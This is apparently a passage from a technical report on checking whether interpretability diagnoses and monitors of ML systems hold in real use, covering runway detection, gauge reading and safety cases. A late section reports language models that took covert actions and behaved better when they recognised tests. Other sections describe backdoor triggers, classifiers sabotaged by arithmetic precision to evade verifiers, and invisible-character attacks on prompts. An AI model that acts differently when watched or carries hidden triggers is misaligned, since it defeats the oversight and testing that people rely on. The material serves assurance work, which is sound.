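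CV_j = (standard deviation of the four rates p_js) / (mean of the four rates).

An atom with rates of 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8% and 2.0% has a CV of 0.07, while one active on 4% of patches in X-Plane and never elsewhere has a CV of 1.73. The team placed the dividing line at the median, so half of the atoms, about 256, count as contentful whatever the network has learned, even if it ignores runways altogether.

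The team also showed the patches that activated selected atoms most strongly. The contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic ones to rendering artefacts and textures. This is encouraging, but the published figure covers only four atoms of each kind, from a set the team describes as slightly curated. An atom may also respond to different features when it activates more weakly.

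An atom can be active equally often in every source and still support a shortcut. Valentin and colleagues give the example of clear skies. If all the sources share them, the test would classify an atom for clear sky as contentful. The horizon could provide a less obvious shortcut. In LARD 2.0, the aircraft is always between 1.8° and 5.2° above a point near the start of the runway, so that point appears roughly 30 to 80 pixels below the horizontal in the original images. In all four sources, a network could use the horizon to narrow down where the runway must be, but it could be misled if mountains or haze hid the true horizon. Nobody has shown that this network uses the cue, but the content test could not detect it if it did.

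The four sources are also less varied than they might seem. Bougacha and colleagues found that runway detectors trained on ArcGIS images did reasonably well on Bing Maps images, and vice versa, because both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Detectors trained only on X-Plane did poorly on every other source.

### How much the output relies on each kind

The *reliance score* is meant to measure how much an atom contributes to the output:

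score_j = ‖W d_j‖ × average of |x_j|.

W contains the weights for all four corners, so ‖W d_j‖ is the size of the change in the four corner scores when atom j is added at a strength of one. The second factor is the atom's average strength over all patches, counting zero wherever it is inactive. Adding up the scores of the contentful atoms and dividing by the total gives the share of reliance on content. The team trained five networks from a version already trained on other photographs, and five from scratch:

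| Starting point | Median test error | Mean test error | Share of reliance on contentful atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels | 82% (±5) |
| From scratch | 3.2 pixels | 7.4 pixels | 80% (±4) |

The shares are too close to tell apart, although the networks trained from scratch made much larger errors. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot explain this difference in errors, but they suggest that the focus on contentful atoms may explain why both kinds of network did well on the test set. Testing this would require a network with a low share, and the study has none.

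The score also favours frequent atoms because it multiplies by how often each atom is active. Suppose every atom has the same effect on the corner scores and the same strength when active, and that each contentful atom is active on 2.5% of patches and each stylistic one on 0.625%, giving an average of eight active atoms per patch. The contentful share is then 80%, even though the last step of the network treats all atoms alike. To show a preference for content, the team would need to compare the 82% with the contentful atoms' share of total activation, calculated without the factor ‖W d_j‖. The study does not report this comparison.

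Frequent atoms can have uneven rates, but very frequent ones tend to have even rates because no rate can exceed 100%. An atom that is active on 80% of patches on average can have a CV of at most 0.43, while one that is active on 1% can reach 1.73. A few unusual images can also make a very rare atom's rates uneven. Part of the 82% could therefore come from a link between frequency and evenness. The size of that part depends on how the rates are distributed, which the published figures do not show.

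Another weakness comes from the network's last step, which compares each patch's score with those of the other patches. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output, so an atom that is equally strong on every patch would get a high reliance score but have no effect on the predicted corners. An atom that is active only on the few patches around a corner might determine the predicted corner and still get a low reliance score, because the average includes all the background patches.

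The score ‖W d_j‖ has one advantage over a probe, which is that it comes directly from the weights the network uses to compute the corner scores as a weighted sum of the embedding. But it covers only this last step, so it cannot show how the earlier layers decided that a patch contains a runway edge, and those layers could have used a shortcut. It also leaves out any part of an embedding that the eight atoms don't describe, which could be enough to move a corner by a few pixels.

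Valentin and colleagues did not intervene on the atoms, and they leave switching off individual atoms to future work. The 82% is therefore an estimate from weights and averages. Nobody has yet measured how far the corners would move without the stylistic atoms.

### A monitor that looks for the right atoms

Valentin and colleagues call an image *out-of-model-scope* if the network has failed to find the features it needs in that image. They link only their monitor for such images to EASA's idea of a situation representation.

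The monitor first averages the patch embeddings, using the shares α_pk that determine the corners, and describes this summary with at most eight atoms. Write a_j = 1 if atom j is among them and 0 if it is not. The estimated probability that the image is in scope is

σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The team required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive, so the monitor leans towards rejection unless it finds atoms that count in the image's favour. With invented values of b = −4 and β = 2 for each of three atoms, the probability is 2% if none of them is present, 12% if one is and 88% if all three are.

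A penalty on the sum of the β values set most of them to zero. At one penalty strength, an average of 34 atoms remained, 78% of them contentful. The other seven or so were stylistic, so in some images the monitor's finding that the network can be trusted depends partly on an atom tied to one rendering style.

The team tested the monitor on crops that contained the runway and on crops from the same images that left out all four of its corners. The monitor's AUROC (another name for the AUC used for the X-ray classifiers) was 0.96.

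Telling these two kinds of crop apart is much easier than finding the network's mistakes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace the idea of a model's scope to work by Guérin and colleagues, who define it as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. If acceptable means an average error of at most two pixels, nearly half of the ordinary test crops would be out of scope, but every ordinary crop in the monitor's training data was labelled as in scope. The test does not show whether the monitor gives lower scores to crops in which the network misplaces a visible runway.

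Valentin and colleagues also did not compare the monitor with a simpler one, such as a classifier trained directly on the embeddings to recognise a runway. The monitor could also be compared with the geometric check in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which computes the aircraft position that best fits the four predicted corners and rejects the prediction if the fit is too poor. The check clearly separated normal predictions from ones in which the far end of the runway was 184 metres out of place. However, it can miss errors that move all the corners together to fit another possible position. If the atom monitor caught such errors, it would add to what the geometric check can detect.

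The atom monitor can report which expected atoms were missing. Dario and colleagues object that rules about neuron values are opaque and uninformative from a safety point of view. Named atoms could answer this objection if the names are accurate.

### What an AUROC of 0.96 means in flight

An AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds, but an aircraft would use only one. The engineer has to choose that threshold by weighing the bad images it would catch against the good ones it would reject.

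As an illustration, suppose the monitor's scores follow a normal distribution for good images and another for bad ones, with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.96 then puts the two averages about 2.48 standard deviations apart. Rejecting only 1% of good images requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below their average, which is just 0.15 above the average for bad images. About 56% of the bad images fall below it. Other thresholds give:

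| Good images rejected | Bad images caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 27% |

Valentin and colleagues do not report such figures for their monitor, and its scores may not follow normal distributions. Other distributions with the same AUROC can give quite different results. For example, an AUROC of 0.96 can arise when 92% of bad images score below every good image and the rest have the same score distribution as good ones. The monitor then catches 92% of bad images at a 1% false-alarm rate. The same AUROC can also arise when 92% of good images score above every bad image and the rest have the same score distribution as bad ones, in which case the monitor catches only 12.5% of bad images at that false-alarm rate.

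A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a system that processes video. Valentin and colleagues' 2025 network handled 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. At 70 metres a second, the part of the approach covered by LARD 2.0 lasts about 82 seconds, which gives about 2,450 images at 30 a second. The monitor would wrongly reject about 25 of them. Limiting false alarms to one per approach would reduce the detection rate to about 19% in the normal illustration. An engineer could require several rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but successive frames look much alike, so this would help less than if the images were independent.

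Measured results from other fields show the same difficulty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the activations of language-model agents. On one dataset, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of cases at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%. On another, the monitor caught 72% despite a lower AUROC of 0.935. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unusual frames produced a median of about 32,000 false alarms per hour of video, which has 36,000 frames at ten frames a second.

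AUROC can still be useful for choosing between monitors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, and for eight of them the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms when set to catch 95% of anomalies. But an assessor needs the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold the deployed monitor will use.

### Experiments that would strengthen the case

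The study supports only the claim that some of the network's features respond to runway structure in several image styles, and that a small set of features is enough to distinguish most crops with a runway from crops without its corners. The team would need further tests to claim that the network ignores style when it locates the corners, but most of these tests could use existing images.

The simplest test would be to give the network the same aircraft position in all four styles and measure how far the predicted corners move. The researchers would have to allow for small differences in where each program places the runway. They could also change only the colour of the painted square. The prediction should then move to the other runway, and a network that failed this test could guide an aircraft to the wrong one. The analysis of atoms leaves out the patch with the square, so it does not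 address this risk directly.

Next, the researchers could replace every embedding with its eight-atom description and run the last step again. If the median error stayed near 1.9 pixels, the atoms would contain enough information to find the corners. The researchers could then fix the stylistic atoms at their average strengths and, for comparison, do the same with other atoms that are equally frequent and strong. If the network relies on content, the predicted corners should barely move when the stylistic atoms are fixed or swapped between two renderings of the same approach, but they should move when the contentful atoms are swapped between images with the runway in different places.

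Testing the reliance score requires a network known to depend on style. Bougacha and colleagues' results suggest training one only on X-Plane images. If that network's contentful share were also near 80%, the score would not be useful for detecting the dependence. The researchers should fit the dictionary and choose the dividing line on training images, then check whether the contentful atoms are active at similar rates in the fifth source, Flight Simulator, which the study did not use. Flight Simulator can also produce clouds and darkness, so the researchers could use it to test whether any of the atoms respond to good weather.

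For the monitor, a bad image should be one in which the runway is visible but the corner error exceeds a limit set in advance. The researchers should keep whole airports out of the monitor's training data, choose the threshold before the test, and report how many bad images the monitor catches that the geometric check misses. LARD 2.0 contains only artificial images, so they would need to repeat the test on footage from real approaches.

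## Deciding whether the diagnosis holds in open use

Even footage from real approaches would test the landing network only in the conditions somebody had filmed. A diagnosis has the same limit, because it describes one set of weights, running on one computer, with inputs that the analysts chose. Before relying on it in service, an assessor has to check five conditions:

1. The inputs in use meet the procedure's preconditions. The assessor can list the preconditions that the diagnosis implies, then measure how often recorded inputs from the workplace break them.
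2. The network that runs is the one the analysts examined. The assessor can compare the two sets of weights and run the same inputs through both versions.
3. Software and people use the output in the way the diagnosis assumed. The assessor can follow a sample of real cases from the output to the final action.
4. Nothing in use can trigger behaviour outside the analysed task. The developer can search for triggers, and can limit what the system is able to do if one exists.
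5. Somebody finds out about any departure in time to prevent harm. The operator can introduce faults on purpose and time the response.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee any of these. Gao and colleagues correctly explained how their small model closes brackets, and their account implies that the model will fail on long nested lists. Whether this failure rules out a particular job depends on whether users will write such lists.

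### Inputs outside the training range

The simplest precondition is that each input lies within the range of the training data. *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (Zhang, 2026) studies a simulated robot that uses a trained classifier to choose between two ways of acting when physical conditions change, based on sensor data. Zhang froze the classifier and tested it on three kinds of change that were absent from its training, such as a delay in the motors. It chose correctly in 81 of 96 cases (84%), which suggests that it mostly works and needs a little more training.

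But all 15 errors were among the 30 decisions for which only the full sensor recording contained the answer. On those 30, the classifier gave the same answer with the same confidence, 0.8775, every time. It was right half the time because the two answers were equally common. Some values in the recordings were 28,806 standard deviations from the mean, compared with at most 10.2 in training. The classifier compares each input with stored training examples, and at that distance every similarity was zero, so its output was constant.

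The classifier does use the recordings within its training range, although an analyst who saw only these 30 decisions might conclude that it ignores them. Within that range, replacing a recording with one that called for the opposite answer changed the predicted probability by 0.915 on average. Zhang worked out this explanation after seeing the results. A range check before deployment would have exposed the problem without any analysis of the classifier's internals.

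### Taxi routes and the map behind them

An input can also break a precondition even when every part of it is familiar. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. The transformers had to predict the next direction without being given the map.

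The team made three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks through the city. The model trained on each set chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. Given new pairs of start and destination, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model keeps track of the current state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

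They therefore tested whether a model treats equivalent states alike. The state of a journey consists of the current intersection and the destination. If two routes lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. The team sampled such pairs of routes and looked for a continuation that the model accepted after one route but rejected after the other. A continuation counted as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* score is the average share of pairs for which they found no such continuation.

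A model could get a perfect compression score by treating every place alike, so the team also tested pairs of routes that lead to different states. Suppose a driver can go north from either of two corners, but can then turn east only after starting from the first. It takes both moves, "north, east", to tell the corners apart. For each pair of states, the team found the shortest sequences that are legal from one and illegal from the other. *Distinction recall* is the share of these sequences that the model also treats as legal from the one state and illegal from the other.

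Finally, the team added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours per step | Valid routes, 10% detours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
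| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The drop to 69% is worse than it looks, because nearly every journey with a detour may have failed. The shortest routes average about 40 tokens. If the test journeys were of similar length, a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect only about a third of them, which is close to the 31% that failed.

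The team also reconstructed a map from each model's directions. For the model trained on random walks, the best of the three, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors in using an accurate map therefore do not fully explain the model's mistakes.

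A probe could recover the current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases, so an analyst relying on probes would have concluded that these models tracked their location. But two of the models used that information poorly once a detour took a journey off its expected course.

The model trained on shortest routes may still be acceptable where drivers are never forced off the route, but few cities are like that. The random-walk model's results suggest that training on wandering journeys would help. That model still completed 97% of journeys when half of its turns were replaced at random, and 74% when three-quarters were.

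Developers can run the same kind of test on other systems if they can say which inputs are equivalent. Two X-rays of the same lungs with different corner markers should get the same answer, and an X-ray of sicker lungs should get a different one. The exact scores are harder to transfer because calculating them requires a complete set of states and rules, which is available for a street map or a board game but not for X-rays.

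### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a related question about physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out data. The simulations all used Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

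The team then trained the model further to predict the force itself, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

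This experiment shows what the model learns when someone gives it a new task. It is mainly a reason not to reuse a network, or the evidence for it, for a related task, because it does not show that the model's orbit predictions are unreliable.

It also does not show that transformers cannot learn the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these representations explained only 86% of its variation. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly compute the distance the law requires.

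Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions to work from, the transformers fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits. When the team restricted them to the most recent positions, they represented forces, as Newton did. Over a short time step Δt, the force procedure needs only two positions:

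r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(r(t))Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is the acceleration due to gravity at that position.

Both procedures predict an undisturbed orbit well, but they rely on different assumptions. If a spacecraft briefly fired its engine, a procedure that fits one ellipse to the whole history would mix points from two orbits. The force procedure would be right again as soon as it had two positions from after the burn. Someone who knows which procedure the network uses can therefore decide in advance whether to exclude engine burns from the operational domain.

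### The analysed network and the running one

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

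*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about a network with exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the network that runs in practice. The researchers took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. The result of each sum depends on the precision or the order of the calculation, and the network misbehaves when the result matches a particular setting. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten together.

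The team tried eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them missed the sabotage that depended on precision and the hardest version that depended on the order of addition. The verifiers included a version of β-CROWN, which is part of the tool that won the 2026 verification competition.

These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary rounding would not reverse a classifier's answers wholesale. An assessor who trusts the supplier can worry less about this attack, but small rounding differences can still change the result when two answers are nearly tied. Szász and colleagues expect that a proof covering the running network will need strong assumptions about the computer. If the order of operations never changes, a verifier can follow the same order with the same precision and rounding. A constant order is more realistic for a fixed flight computer than for a shared cluster of graphics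 processors.

Language models often run on clusters of several devices. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared medical models running on a single device with the same models running on several. They put ordinary medical questions to HuatuoGPT2-7B with the same weights, prompts and settings, and its outputs differed between the two set-ups for about 25% of the questions in an American set, 26% in a Chinese set and 46% in a third set. A different output is not necessarily worse, and the comparison does not show which set-up was right more often. The result comes from one model on one pair of set-ups, but it is enough to show that test results from a single device may not describe the service that patients use.

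Wang and colleagues also report much higher rates from a deliberate search for disagreements. They altered images slightly to find versions that the single device would classify correctly and the multi-device system would not. The search succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with two vision models, and for 32% to 98% with three models that handle both images and text. Because the images were altered to cause disagreement, these rates don't predict how often the two systems will disagree on ordinary images.

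Running only the most sensitive layers at higher precision reduced the average success rate of the search from 56% to 21%. This did not work reliably, and the search still succeeded 86% of the time with one combination of model and software.

A developer can look for fragile answers by comparing the scores from both systems. If no score changes by more than η, an answer that leads by more than 2η cannot change. For example, if the largest difference is 0.02, an answer that leads by 0.05 will stay the same. The largest difference found in a sample may understate the true maximum, so the developer should allow a margin and send close cases to a person.

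### Changes that call for a new diagnosis

Some changes alter the weights themselves. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. The toy X-ray classifier reports disease if a·c + b·m exceeds one half. If a = 0.52 and b = 0.48, a patient with a cloudy patch and no marker scores 0.52, so the classifier detects the disease. Rounding both weights to the nearest quarter makes each 0.5. The same patient then scores exactly 0.5, and the classifier misses the disease. The test images, where patch and marker always occur together, still score 1 or 0, so the test result is unchanged even though the classifier now depends on the marker.

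*Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples, usually to adapt a network to a particular job. It can change any weight, so the earlier diagnosis can no longer be assumed to hold. That diagnosis is still a useful first hypothesis, because analysts already know which parts to examine and which interventions to repeat.

The checks below are judgements about what is proportionate, not requirements from a standard.

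| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Same weights and software on another machine of the same type | Compare outputs on a stored set of reference inputs |
| New software library, processor, batch size or number of devices | Compare outputs and leads on the reference inputs, and redo any proof for the new arithmetic |
| Quantisation | Repeat the interventions and the tests of predicted failures. Start a new diagnosis if the results differ |
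| Fine-tuning or retraining | Carry out a new diagnosis |
| New standing instructions, tools or sources of text for a language model | Repeat the interventions with the new set-up. Start a new diagnosis if the task or the permitted actions differ |
| New camera, hospital or group of users | Check the preconditions on inputs recorded there |

### From output to action

A diagnosis of the network ends at its output, but harm depends on what the rest of the system does with that output. In another of Zhang's experiments, a simulated walking robot added learned corrections to its movements, and the software cut back any correction that exceeded a declared limit. Zhang had allowed for cuts to 5% of the components of the corrections, but the software cut 19% to 22% of them. The robot therefore often made movements that the network had not chosen, and even a perfect account of the network's choices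 would not have correctly described what the robot did.

The test can also assume something that is impossible in use. One of Zhang's methods passed every check on several tasks by choosing among four candidate movements after reading the opening steps of each, all run from the same starting point. This requires returning to the starting point after every attempt, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot that acts once.

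People can also change what an output means by using it differently. A hospital might use an X-ray classifier to decide which images a radiologist reads first, so a case the classifier misses waits longer. If the hospital later lets staff skip the images marked negative, the radiologist who would have caught the error never sees the image, even though the network, its procedure and its error rate are the same.

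### A general model in a narrow job

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to route each referral letter to one of three departments. Analysts might learn which words and phrases determine its choice. But the narrow job limits only what the hospital asks for and doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still write programs, give medical advice or follow instructions that somebody has put in a letter.

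The X-ray classifier can only output a score. The hospital can restrict the language model in a similar way by accepting only the three department names as output and giving the model no access to email, files or the internet. The worst result of an unexpected trigger is then a letter sent to the wrong department. If the model can also reply to patients or change records, a diagnosis of how it sorts letters covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

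Searching for triggers cannot replace such limits, because a tester may never try the right one, such as the year that triggers insecure code in Barez and colleagues' example. The sabotaged digit classifiers are even harder to catch by examining inputs, because their trigger is the computer they run on.

The model may also receive characters that a reader cannot see. Wang and colleagues added invisible characters to multiple-choice medical questions, choosing ones that brought the model's two leading answers close together. The single-device and two-device systems then gave different answers. With one of the two software frameworks they tried, this worked on every question for three of the four language models. A program can remove invisible characters before the text reaches the model, and the analysts should run their tests with that program in place.

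### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

A language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, describes training two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to the task. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

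However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found by experiment that the models took covert actions less often when they reasoned that they were being evaluated, and more often when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

Later measurements support this. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the end of that month, found that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo had seen so much evaluation awareness in early tests that it did not expect to learn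 much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Counting such remarks probably underestimates the problem, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Test recognition can greatly weaken a reliability claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs without a failure support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of those runs as tests and behaves differently when it does, only 300 of them are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1%.

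A diagnosis has the same weakness if analysts recover the procedure only from prompts that look like tests. This is easier to fix for a model with a narrow job than for one with a wide range of tasks, because a realistic sample is easier to collect. The hospital can, with permission, replay real letters in the same format, so that the test looks the same as ordinary work. Analysts can then compare the activations on replayed letters with those on test prompts. If they find a feature that separates the two, they can suppress it and see whether the choice of department changes.

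### Noticing a departure in time

Conditions change during use, and an operator has to notice before too many people are harmed. Checking a sample of answers can be a slow way to detect a change. Suppose an X-ray classifier handles 100 patients a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and then a software update to the X-ray machine raises the error rate to 5%. A radiologist rereads ten random images a day, and the hospital raises an alarm if at least four of the last 100 rereads find an error.

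In a normal ten-day period, this rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. In the ten days after the update, it detects the problem about 74% of the time, and by then about 50 patients have had a wrong answer. Rereading more images would help, but it would take more of the radiologist's time.

Monitoring a precondition can catch a problem sooner. If the diagnosis shows that the classifier is sensitive to image sharpness, the hospital can measure sharpness on every image, or have the system stop when the machine reports a new software version. That would catch the update on the first patient. In Zhang's experiment, even a log of outputs would have raised suspicion, because the same confidence value would have appeared 30 times.

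These monitors cover only the departures someone expected, so the hospital still needs the slower rereading for the rest. With either method, people need a safe way to respond to an alarm. A radiologist can read the X-ray unaided, and a pilot can abandon a landing if the out-of-model-scope monitor rejects the image early enough.

### Choosing a response

These checks lead to one or more of four decisions. For example, an assessor might restrict a system to certain hospitals and require a monitor there. If the required restriction, monitor or analysis is not practical, the system should not go into use.

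| What the checks found | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All five conditions hold for the version that will run | Approve, for the stated operational domain only | A network with a few measured inputs, fixed software and known limits on each input |
| The procedure fails on a kind of input that the operator can keep out | Restrict the domain | A model that closes brackets, with a limit on the length of nested lists |
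| A trigger could cause harm beyond the job | Restrict the outputs and permissions | A letter sorter that can output only three department names |
| The operator cannot keep bad inputs out, but can recognise them in time and has a safe alternative | Add a monitor | An X-ray classifier that passes images of unusual sharpness to a radiologist |
| The running version gives different answers from the analysed one | Repeat the analysis on the running version | A medical model moved from one device to several |
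| Someone has fine-tuned the network or given it a new task | Repeat the analysis from the start | An orbit predictor retrained to predict forces |
| The model may have recognised the tests | Repeat the analysis with inputs recorded from the job | A language model whose reasoning mentions an evaluation |

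## Writing the diagnosis into an assurance argument

Other people need to be able to check an assessor's reasons for any of these decisions. Engineers set out such reasons in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They often call it a safety case when it concerns safety. Regulators in some industries require a safety case, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives British nuclear energy as an example.

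### Claims, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about some object. *Evidence* is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

For the X-ray classifier, the claim might be that swapping the laterality marker never changes the diagnosis. The evidence might be a log of 500 swaps in which no diagnosis changed. The argument is that a classifier that relied on the marker would have changed some diagnoses. Writing this out shows that the claim is too strong, because by the rule of three, 500 swaps without a change are still consistent with diagnoses changing in up to 0.6% of swaps.

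A large claim usually rests on several sub-claims, each with its own evidence. A case also includes its context, such as the hospitals and machines it covers, and anything assumed without proof. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only in this context. They draw their cases in the *Goal Structuring Notation*, a standard type of diagram in which claims appear as goals and evidence as solutions.

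A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It may contradict the claim, for example if a single patient's diagnosis changes with the marker. It may discredit the evidence, for example if someone ran the swaps on an older version of the network. It may also undermine the inference from the evidence to the claim. If all 500 images came from one hospital, the claim could be false at other hospitals even if the log is accurate.

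Authors should look for defeaters themselves and record the ones they cannot answer, because a case written only to win approval can hide a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

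### Two methods from York

Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, describe a process called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers follow it while they build a machine-learning component, and finish with a safety case for that component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to.
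2. Turn the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the component.
3. Specify and check the data for training and testing.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is installed.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a partly written argument with blanks for project details. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that using one in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

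Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a car that recognises road signs. The car might miss a stop sign, read a 30 mph limit as 60, or apply a sign for a motorway exit to the main carriageway and stop there. How much harm each error can do depends on the car and the road, so the process starts with the hazards rather than the network's accuracy. They designed AMLAS mainly for conventional networks, not for large language models.

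A diagnosis fits most naturally into the fifth stage, where it can help explain why the network passed its tests. If it reveals a shortcut, AMLAS allows the developers to return to the third stage and collect data in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the answer.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a pattern for arguing a narrower claim, that people can understand a model well enough for a particular purpose. Anyone using the pattern has to show that they chose the right method and that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, in a form they can use. A certifier may need the full diagnosis before approval, while an operator at night may need only a picture with the needle's position marked.

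The method also has to be faithful to the model. Ward and Habli separate this from whether users find the explanation satisfying, and they cite work showing that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead. It may not capture cause and effect, and several quite different explanations may match equally well, much as Méloux and colleagues found for circuits.

Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in a similar order, so Ward and Habli argue that the system's logic is transparent to them. The order of the steps is transparent, but nobody has interpreted either network. If the first network drew a plausible but wrong map, the design would help only if a clinician compared the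 map with the scan and noticed the error.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explainability methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient alone.

### Cases for general-purpose models

Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that older safety cases suit systems whose behaviour their builders knew in advance. With a general-purpose model, developers discover many abilities only after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may change the model without telling its users. Their templates therefore cover several kinds of claim, argument and evidence, and mechanistic evidence is one of seven evidence families.

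The hospital model that sorts referral letters could run into two of these problems. If doctors disagree about where some letters should go, the hospital cannot measure the model's accuracy on those letters, but it can claim that the model does no worse than the clerks who sort letters now. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of comparative argument has a weakness, because often nobody ever certified the existing system either. Before relying on the comparison, the hospital should find out how often the clerks' mistakes delay treatment.

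If the supplier updates the model, the hospital's evidence could immediately be out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose linking the assurance case to live measurements and revising it as the system changes. A program can rerun a set of test letters after every update, but a diagnosis is harder to redo. A hospital that relies on one should therefore insist on a fixed version of the model, or stop using the model when the version changes.

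### An invented example: reading a pressure gauge

The plant, the network and all the figures in this example are invented.

A steam vessel can safely hold up to 14 bar. Its pressure gauge is a dial marked from 0 to 16 bar, and a camera photographs the dial once a second. A network reads the pressure from each photograph, and a short program turns off the burner if the reading rises to 12 bar. The vessel also has a mechanical relief valve, so the plant accepts that the camera system may fail on up to one in 100 occasions.

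The hazard is that the vessel bursts. The camera system contributes to this hazard if the network reads excessive pressure as normal. A reading that is too high would reduce production but would not endanger anyone.

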